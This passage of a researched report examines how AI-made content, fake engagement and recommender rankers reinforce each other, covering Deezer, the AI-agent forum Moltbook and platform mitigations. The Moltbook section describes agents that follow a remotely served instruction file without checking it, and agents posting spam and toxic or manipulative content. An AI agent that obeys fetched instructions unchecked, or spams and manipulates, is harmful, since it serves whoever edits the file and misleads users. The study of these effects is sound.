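| Real engagement | Roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams |

The last row is a calculation. If 1% to 3% of streams are of AI tracks and 85% of those streams are fraudulent, the remaining 15% are real. The fraud rate is a maximum for 2025, so real listening in 2026 may be somewhat higher.

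Comparing AI tracks' half of uploads with their 3% of streams is partly misleading, because uploads are all new while streams cover the entire catalog, including decades of established hits. New human-made songs must also have a much smaller share of streams than of uploads. A fairer test would compare how often people play AI and human tracks uploaded on the same day, but Deezer does not report this.

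Deezer attributes the low listening figures to its decision to stop recommending AI music. This is plausible, because most listeners cannot hear the difference. In an Ipsos survey commissioned by Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people failed to tell two AI songs and one human song apart. The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists* quotes Deezer's chief executive as saying that 43% of people who switch from other services already have AI tracks in their playlists. However, a single track in a long playlist would be enough to count, and Deezer sells the detection tool used to produce its figures.

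Deezer had no comparison group that continued to receive recommendations of AI tracks. Its figures therefore measure only how much people listen when they have to find the music themselves, and cannot be used to estimate how much they would listen if a ranker promoted it. They do show that a huge supply of tracks need not attract a large audience when the ranker does not recommend them.

### Scores without an audience

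The fraud on Deezer is meant to capture royalties, which streaming services pool and divide according to use, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains. Suppose a pool of €1,000 covers 100,000 plays. A fraudster who adds 10,000 automated plays gets about €91, and everyone else's payment falls by about 9%. AI generators help fraudsters by supplying thousands of tracks, so that no single track needs a suspicious number of plays.

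No one listens to the music, so it does not have to appeal to anyone. Fake plays therefore favor whatever escapes the service's fraud detection, rather than better or even catchier songs. If a service let such plays influence its recommendations, its ranker would also learn preferences that no listener has.

An unusually high share of AI music's streams are fraudulent, but most fraudulent streams are of other music. Across Deezer's whole catalog, 8% of streams were fraudulent in 2025. Even if AI tracks made up 3% of all streams and 85% of those were fake, they would account for less than a third of the fraudulent streams. Deezer does not pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent.

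Fake engagement is also sold on social media. NATO StratCom COE, a research center on strategic communications, tested the market for fake engagement on seven platforms. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 likes, views and other responses. The platforms removed just over half of the identified accounts on average, but Instagram and TikTok removed only a small share.

Fake responses can also lead to real ones, as the artificial upvotes did in the comment experiment described earlier. A producer might then copy a video whose early success came from bought likes.

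Automated accounts on TikTok may be less successful than they appear. During the month of monitoring, 19 of the accounts lost more than 100 followers each. Stanusch and colleagues suggest that these may have been fake followers that TikTok removed, but they could not check how many of the 4.5 billion views came from people.

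## A social network where AI agents post and vote

Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, is the closest real example of AI systems both making content and rating it. Only AI agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks through software, are supposed to post and vote there, though their owners can watch.

Meta bought the site in March 2026, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026). It was still active in mid-June, when Lai, Woemmel and colleagues finished collecting 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026).

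### A checklist every half hour

Moltbook is modeled on the forum site Reddit. Agents post in communities devoted to a topic, comment on posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. An agent's karma is a running total of the approval its posts and comments have received. The feed ranks posts by score, so upvotes can give a post more exposure.

The agents mostly run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps a language model working on its owner's computer and starts a list of recurring tasks every 30 minutes. To join Moltbook, an agent loads an instruction file that tells it to add the site to this list. Each time it checks the site, the agent downloads a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follows the instructions in it. It reads the feed and may comment or post. Moltbook can therefore change what thousands of agents do by editing one file.

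### Many comments and few votes

In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. They found that 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. Downvotes were even rarer, with only 1,084 across all the comments.

Karma was extremely concentrated. Its Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, was 0.935, though one passage of the paper gives 0.966. The coefficient would be 0.935 if 6.5% of the agents shared all the karma equally and the rest had none. The median agent had 1 point and the mean was 29.

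Some of this karma probably didn't come from votes on posts. The agent with the most karma had 235,000 points but only four posts, and no post in the data had more than 7,858 upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that such accounts got their karma outside the normal voting process, though upvoted comments or deleted posts might explain part of it.

Estimates of how unequally votes were spread across posts vary. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites an early finding that the top 10% of posts took 96.64% of all upvotes, which implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.87. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports values between 0.52 and 0.72 for three periods in the first three weeks, calculated after removing spam.

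Longer posts were much more likely to get a response. Posts of 1 to 10 words got some engagement 16.6% of the time, compared with 84.8% for posts of 500 words or more. But length had almost no correlation with the number of upvotes (0.06). Spam may explain part of the difference in engagement, since 64% of posts in the largest community were automated commands to create cryptocurrency tokens, typically a single short line of code.

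The author's karma predicted engagement better than anything else Zerhoudi and colleagues measured. Cumulative advantage would produce this pattern, but karma also includes the votes a post has already received, so some of the link is automatic.

Comment and vote counts often diverged. The site listed 99,463 comments for one post that had two upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the agents' instructions, because commenting was a step in heartbeat.md, while upvoting appeared only as advice in a separate reference file. On posts that received comments, the first typically arrived within 55 seconds, and about 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to what they answered. A comment on Moltbook may therefore show only that an agent was running its checklist when the post appeared in the feed.

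Still, posts with more comments tended to have more upvotes (a correlation of 0.32). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) also found a relationship in a larger dataset, but upvotes grew less than proportionally with the size of the discussion, unlike on human platforms.

### What changed when the instructions changed

Using old copies of the instruction files from the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes and compared the site before and after each one. A limit on comments at the end of January had no visible effect. The other five changes were followed by these shifts:

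| Date in 2026 | Change | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on what new agents can do in their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent: 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community | Cryptocurrency posts there: 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
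| 25 February | Puzzle to solve before a post becomes public; looser rules on following others | Posts flagged as spam: 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New checklist that includes upvoting and discourages needless posts | Posts: 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

They conclude that agents obey hard limits and ignore advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. The evidence for hard limits is fairly good, but every agent received each change at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. For example, the limits on new agents came a day before a surge in token spam. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 356,389 token posts on 9 February, 96% of that day's total. If many of the new agents were spam accounts that posted but never commented, their first-day activity would have been low even without the limits.

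The March change is the best available test of whether agents failed to vote mainly because voting was not a step in their instructions. If that was the main reason, upvotes should have risen sharply after the new checklist told agents to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy". But the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%.

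This test is weak because it covers only four days after the change, and the newest comments had less time to collect votes. The new wording also let agents choose not to vote. The instructions probably explain why agents commented so much, but there is no proof that they also explain why agents rarely voted.

### Does karma filter for quality?

Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) take a more favorable view of karma in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*. In a sample of 3,050 posts, agents with more karma tended to have more followers (a correlation of 0.43). The number of posts an agent had written was less closely related to its follower count (0.25). They interpret karma as a sign of trust, and the weaker link with posting as evidence that agents filter out noise.

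A correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers accounts for about 18% of the variation in followers. Agents may follow others with high karma, or agents with many followers may collect more votes. Ting and colleagues did not measure the quality of the posts separately, so they cannot show that better posts earned more karma. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between karma and followers (0.001) in a much larger dataset, although a few accounts with huge karma totals could distort that figure.

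Other evidence suggests that votes were a poor filter. The ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content, as classified by software, received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. In one popular post, the author complained that Moltbook rewards "reaction over truth, utility, or reliability". The platform itself carried out the largest removal of spam. Chen and colleagues found that 57,093 posts disappeared between their two rounds of data collection in February, and about 87% of them contained typical spam terms.

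### Did scores change what agents wrote next?

Even a good filter creates a closed loop only if scores affect later content or exposure. Scores plausibly affect exposure on Moltbook, since its feed ranks posts by score. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) tried to predict which communities an agent would join next. Suggesting the most popular communities worked better than a standard method that learns each agent's preferences, and agents' descriptions of themselves did not improve the predictions. This suggests that the site's structure guides which communities agents join, but the researchers had no record of what each agent had seen and did not test whether votes changed later posts.

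In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents' later posts become more like their high-scoring ones. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of, for example, ten, and took the top and bottom 30% of each group by score. Then they checked whether the next group was closer in meaning to the top posts and further from the bottom ones. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with the scores shuffled at random within each group.

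The real and shuffled scores gave almost the same result, and on average agents' posts did not move toward successful posts. The same was true of wording. Agents' posts also did not become more similar to posts they had commented on. Li and colleagues also found that the most influential agents, judged by who commented on whom, changed from day to day, so attention was less permanent than the karma totals suggest.

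The test is limited because more than half of all posts had no upvotes, so the "successful" and "unsuccessful" posts in a group may often have differed little. The result shows that agents did not adapt to the votes they received in the site's first weeks, but they might adapt to more informative votes.

Feng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that agents respond strongly to social rewards. They compared each agent's posts before and after its most upvoted one. Among agents with the most karma, about 60% of posts came after the top post. For 71% of the 9,214 agents tested, posts became less similar to the agent's description of itself after the top post.

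Neither result shows that votes were the cause. If votes had no effect, an agent's top post would fall at a random point, and roughly half of the agent's posts would come after it. Among agents with less karma, that share was as low as 35%. The drift away from self-descriptions could also have other causes. Feng and colleagues found that similarity generally declined over an agent's first week, and 57% of the posts in their data were token spam, which would not resemble most agents' descriptions. They had no shuffled baseline for either comparison, so Li and colleagues' null result is the stronger evidence.

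Each agent's writing did become less varied over a longer period. Lai and colleagues measured how different an agent's posts and comments were from one another within a week, on a scale where two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Agents averaged 0.49 and Reddit users 0.79. The agents' average fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, while the Reddit users' average did not decline. Agents also became slightly more similar to one another, though this result was less certain.

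Selection by other agents probably did not cause this narrowing. Agents whose output was more varied, or more distinct from other agents' output, tended to receive more replies. If agents had been adjusting their writing to get replies, their output should have become more varied. Lai and colleagues did not test the effect of votes. Output can also narrow without any scoring, as it does in model collapse.

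Votes and ranking therefore do not produce effective selection by themselves. Votes have to distinguish between posts, and they have to influence what gets written next. Researchers built in that second step in the experiments that trained models on simulated audiences' choices. On Moltbook, the checklist for agents did not even include looking at the replies to their own posts until March.

### How far the owners steered

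An owner can complete the feedback loop by watching an agent's scores and changing its instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners set their agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules in text files, and how some give their agents much more freedom than others. People also got around the site's checks on agents to run spam campaigns.

These files have a large effect on how much an agent writes. Wilson and colleagues put 13 agents on Moltbook for a week and varied one part of their setup at a time. With the same model, an agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, while one told to explain things averaged 261. Changing the model while keeping the default personality produced a smaller range, from 92 to 216 words. Each setup had only one agent, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

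Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 others whose agents were relatively distinctive. About 94% of those surveyed had changed their agent's setup. One owner they interviewed broadened an agent's subject from food prices to finance after noticing that it kept responding to the same things. Another, who used an agent for promotion, cared little what it said as long as it earned karma and avoided being flagged as spam.

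An owner like the second one could complete the feedback loop by rewriting the agent's instructions whenever its karma fell. In the survey, 68% of those who answered the question said that other agents' reactions had influenced their own agent quite a bit or a great deal. These are respondents' impressions, and Lai and colleagues did not check whether changes to an agent's setup followed changes in its score. Moltbook also doesn't record whether an owner drafted or edited a post, so even if later posts did change in response to votes, a person might have written them.

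## Ways to weaken the loop

Platforms for people have less direct control over their users than Moltbook has over its agents, but they can change which items get exposure, what counts as a good score, and what producers must disclose.

### Reserving places for untested items

A platform can reserve some places in each feed for items that its ranker has shown to few people, so that it can collect data on them. This practice is called exploration.

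In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested reserving places in the feed for new and little-watched videos, at Google on a short-video platform with billions of users. One group of users had these places in their feed and a comparison group did not. The researchers divided the videos as well as the users, because a video that became popular in one group could otherwise have spread to the other. Once a video had collected enough positive responses, it lost access to the reserved places and had to compete like any other.

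Many more videos then succeeded without further help. Compared with the other group, 119% more videos passed 100 additional positive responses within a week, and 54% more passed 10 million within three months. The gap widened over time because creators in the first group also made more videos that found an audience. Exploration can therefore affect what people make as well as what the platform shows.

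Untested videos are often less appealing to viewers than the ones they replace, but Su and colleagues argue that a wider choice has benefits later. In a separate four-week test, they hid a random part of the catalog from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This result supports their argument only indirectly, because hiding random videos is not the exact opposite of testing new ones.

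Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, describe a more flexible method at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Instead of relying only on reserved places, the ranker adds a bonus to the score of items with little exposure:

bonus = α / √(1 + β × number of times shown).

With α = 0.02 and β = 0.01, an item nobody has seen gets a bonus of 0.02. The bonus halves after 300 showings and falls to 0.002 after 9,900. Pinterest also randomly removes past engagement counts from its ranking model's inputs during training, which makes the model rely more on the content.

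To measure the long-term benefit of new items, Pinterest shows one group of users only items from before the test began. Another group also sees new items, but Pinterest removes an equal number of items at random so that both groups have the same number available. The new items led to more successful visits, as the company defines them, and this gain grew by 24% in North America from 2024 to 2025. The number of publishers with a substantial share of engagement nearly doubled over the same year, though that comparison has no control group.

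Cheap AI content makes exploration harder to run fairly. If every upload gets a trial, an account that posts 374 clips a month gets 374 trials, while someone who films one video a week gets four. Pinterest limits this problem by spreading trials across publishers and testing only items that a model rates as promising. But the model's predictions can bring back some of the old bias, and a producer can get around a per-publisher limit by opening more accounts.

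### Dividing clicks by the chance of being seen

Platforms can also correct the click records they already have. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, adapted a method from causal inference called inverse propensity weighting. It divides each click by the chance that the user saw the item. Suppose a search engine shows item A near the top of its results and item B further down:

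| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a searcher sees it | 80% | 20% |
| Clicks in 1,000 searches | 80 | 30 |
| Weight of each click | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 |
| Weighted clicks | 100 | 150 |

A's raw click count is almost three times B's. But B is ahead in the weighted counts, which estimate how many clicks each item would get if all 1,000 searchers saw it.

The estimate for B is less certain because it multiplies a small number of clicks by a large weight. Chance alone typically moves A's weighted count by about 11 and B's by about 27. If only 1% of searchers saw B, each click would count as 100. B would then get no clicks in about 22% of such samples, and its estimate would jump between 0, 100, 200 and so on. Statisticians call this high variance. *Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) points out that it is a particular problem for rare searches, which have little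 data.

*CaliCausalRank* (2026), a method for ranking advertisements, reduces the variance by dividing the weighted responses by the sum of the weights, so a few heavily weighted clicks have less influence. Other methods reduce it by penalizing a new ranker for departing too far from the old one. The thesis *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this keeps the new ranker very close to the old one when data is scarce. In a feedback loop, that would preserve much of the bias that the weighting is meant to remove.

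The platform also needs to know how likely people are to see each position. It can measure this by moving some results at random, though a few users will then see a worse list. An error in this measurement makes the click estimate wrong too. If the search engine used a figure of 10% when 20% of searchers saw B, it would estimate 300 clicks instead of 150.

Joachims and colleagues used their method to improve the results of a working search engine. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, 2024) reports tests of this kind of correction on data from a much larger search engine, China's Baidu. The corrections reliably improved predictions of clicks, but they did not consistently improve rankings as judged by experts.

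Weighting also can't help an item that nobody sees, since there are no clicks to weight. Gudmundsson and colleagues found that such corrections aren't enough when a ranker badly underrates new content, because the ranker then collects too little data about it. Inverse propensity weighting is more useful alongside exploration than in place of it.

### Asking people what they value

Even a perfectly corrected click count measures only clicks. A platform can add other evidence to the score, such as answers to surveys.

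*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video ranker that learns from questionnaires. In a seven-day live test, it increased both reported satisfaction and watch time. A week is too short to show whether people remained satisfied, but the result suggests that a platform can sometimes improve satisfaction without losing engagement.

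Survey answers are scarce, however. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low participation in a research news service's weekly surveys, despite efforts to keep them short. A platform must therefore predict most users' answers. A generator or ranker that optimizes for those predictions can exploit their errors, as Meta's advertising model did with predicted clicks.

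Moehring and colleagues recommend exempting some users from design changes for at least 12 months and publishing the combined results. A test this long could show that a change raised clicks in its first week but later drove people away. It is too slow to guide daily ranking, and companies that reward product teams for quick gains have little reason to wait for the results.

### Re-ranking real feeds

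A ranker can also favor posts that people on opposing sides both value, an approach called bridging. Researchers have tested this and related approaches without a platform's cooperation by using browser extensions to reorder posts before users see them.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. They moved these posts down some users' feeds and up others'. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues compared five alternative rankers with the platforms' own. Some of the alternatives promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, while others replaced political posts or added news.

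| | Experiment on X | Experiment on three platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Summer 2024 | September 2024 to February 2025 |
| Participants | 1,256 | 9,386 |
| Length of changed feed | 7 days | Up to six months |
| Feelings about the parties, on a 100-point scale | 2.1 points warmer toward the other party with hostile posts moved down; 2.5 points colder with them moved up | Gap between own and other party 1.5 points smaller |
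| Effect on use | No significant change | Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 minutes a day |

These effects are small, but the long-term rise in American polarization is also slow. Stray and colleagues estimate that the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party has grown by about 0.6 points a year. A reduction of 1.5 points would reverse about two and a half years of that growth.

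In the longer experiment, only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly, and one of the three changes was unfavorable. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly with the rankers that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. Well-being and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to the idea of agreement across groups, had no significant effect on polarization by itself. It used a language model to predict which posts average Republicans and Democrats would both find valuable, rather than collecting approval from people on both sides. This avoids waiting for real votes, but it replaces human raters with an AI judge, which may have its own biases.

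Neither experiment could test how creators would respond, because only the participants saw the new rankings. Stray and colleagues expect stronger effects if a whole platform adopted such a ranker and creators adapted to it. Creators could also learn to imitate whatever the ranker scores as compassion or reasoning. Choosing the ranker's goal is also political, because someone has to decide which posts count as constructive.

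Interventions can also have unexpected effects because they change the recommender's training data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment on a platform's campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from people's responses to the campaign and changed their feeds, which made the platform more engaging even after the campaign ended.

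### Labels and reach limits

Labels show users where content came from, and a platform can enforce labeling by restricting unlabeled posts. On 2 December 2026, Facebook began limiting the reach of realistic AI-made content that its creators have not disclosed as AI-made. Instagram announced similar rules the same day.

*Mam dość papki na Facebooku. Meta wreszcie ucina zasięgi* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that Facebook's AI disclosure requirement, which already covered photorealistic video and realistic audio, now covers photorealistic images too. Cartoons and light retouching are exempt. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that when Facebook detects an undisclosed item, it tells the creator and stops recommending the item. The creator can restore the item's eligibility by adding the label or asking for a review. Repeated violations lead to restrictions on the whole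 account.

The rule targets deception, so it leaves most of the loop in place. A producer can still post a hundred AI-made videos a day and remain eligible for recommendations by labeling all of them. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, points out that the rule doesn't affect obviously unreal content, such as the popular AI-animated dramas about fruit.

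Snapchat has stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, a policy similar to Deezer's for music. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists this among several steps platforms had taken by August. YouTube has limited payments for AI-made copies of other creators' work, and X has done the same for AI deepfakes. LinkedIn lets users report comments as AI slop.

All these rules depend on detection. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The files carried standard signals identifying them as AI-made, yet the platforms labeled only 61% of them. The platforms also commonly removed those signals after upload, which makes downloaded and reposted copies harder to identify.

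The researchers then had experts examine 500 posts from a larger collection about subjects such as elections and public health. Platforms had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Platforms seem to have improved since 2025, when an audit found that TikTok itself had labeled about 1% of posts from automated accounts, but the samples differ too much to measure the improvement.

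Detectors can also flag human work. In 2024, Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after its tools flagged images that people had only edited with AI, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Meta’s making a change to the way it labels AI*. The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common AI content is. Suppose a detector catches 61% of AI posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If 200 of 1,000 posts are AI-made, it flags 122 correctly and 16 wrongly. If only 20 are AI-made, it flags about 12 correctly and 20 wrongly. Under Facebook's rule, a creator whose human-made post is wrongly flagged loses exposure until a review succeeds.

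Even accurate labels may do little to weaken the loop. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research in which labels that only marked content as AI-generated hardly changed people's intention to engage with a post. In one experiment, labeling AI images reduced belief in the false claims they illustrated. But it also made people more skeptical of true claims with labeled images and more receptive to false claims with human-made images.

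Other studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite found lower engagement with labeled posts. If that is typical, labels would weaken selection for AI content, but they would also give producers a reason not to disclose it. Facebook tries to offset that incentive with a penalty that makes undisclosed posts even less visible.

Few people look beyond an AI label. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports more than 380 billion views of AI labels on Facebook in 29 days of October 2024, and more than 26 million actions such as clicking to learn more. That is about one action per 15,000 views.

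### Platforms that also sell AI tools

Strict limits on AI-made content can conflict with a platform's business interests. Meta develops AI models, has built its chatbot into Facebook and Instagram, and offers Vibes, a feed of AI videos. If it stopped recommending AI-made videos, people who want an audience would have less reason to use its video generator. A platform funded by advertising also earns money from posts that hold attention, whether a person or a model made them.

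Platforms also have incentives to weaken the loop. Users may leave if they find too much repetitive or misleading content, and advertisers may not want to appear beside it. Hutchinson argues that platforms overestimated people's enthusiasm for AI features. Instagram, for example, removed an option to generate AI images of other users by mentioning their profiles.

A disclosure rule is an obvious compromise because it addresses deception while leaving AI tools useful, though Meta may have had other reasons for choosing its rule. Realistic deepfakes can do more harm than cartoon fruit, which is a good reason to treat them differently.

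### Filters and user requests

Filters leave the decision to users. Pinterest has a setting that reduces AI-made content in a user's feed. In October 2026, Facebook introduced a feature that asks users what they want to see (Bell, 2026, *Don't like your Facebook feed?*). A direct request can correct a ranker's wrong inference from a person's clicks, such as when someone repeatedly opens posts to argue with them.

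A filter removes only the AI-made posts that its detector catches. If 30 of 100 posts in a feed are AI-made and the filter catches 61% of them, about 12 remain among 82 posts, so the AI share falls from 30% to about 15%. Producers also lose little exposure if only a few users turn the filter on, so whether it is on by default matters more than whether it is available. Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms offer a choice of recommender systems and make one designed for long-term value the default for minors.

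### European rules on rankers and labels

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including their recommender systems. These platforms must also offer at least one recommendation option that does not use a profile of the user.

A chronological feed meets that requirement and stops past clicks from affecting a post's position. But Moehring and colleagues warn that it rewards spam-like behavior, since every new post goes to the top. Cheap generation makes this worse because the operator of an AI account can post as often as they like.

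The European Commission is now using the Digital Services Act against feedback loops in recommendations. In November 2026, its press release *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced a case about the "rabbit hole effect". The Commission objects that TikTok treats repeated viewing of potentially harmful content, such as videos about weight loss, as a sign of interest and recommends more of it (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026). TikTok disputes the finding.

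In July, the Commission had also objected to personalized recommendations, infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications on Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). The finding against TikTok is preliminary, so the company can still respond before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a violation, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

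Some labeling rules come from a separate law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on their output. Systems already on the market had four more months to comply. Organizations and professionals who publish deepfakes must disclose them visibly, but people acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt.

Neither law requires a platform to label every AI-made post. The Digital Services Act lists labels for deepfakes as one possible way to reduce risk, and the Commission's guidance on elections recommends them. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that labeling by platforms will remain important because users can easily remove the marks and because many users fall under the personal exemption.

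### Changing what producers make

Exploration, inverse propensity weighting, new scores and filters first change what a platform shows. They change production only if producers notice the difference in exposure and respond, as creators did in Google's test. A new score can also change the generator directly if a developer uses it in training. Mixing in reference data also changes the generator, but not the order of posts in a feed.

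Reach limits and payment rules can work even when detection is poor, because they reduce producers' income. Suppose an AI-made video costs $2 to make and earns $3 on average. If a platform detects 61% of such videos and keeps them from earning anything, average income falls to $1.17 and the producer loses money. A producer who spends only $0.40 per video still makes a profit. Under a rule like Facebook's, either producer can avoid the penalty by labeling the video, and would still earn $3 on average unless the label reduces engagement.
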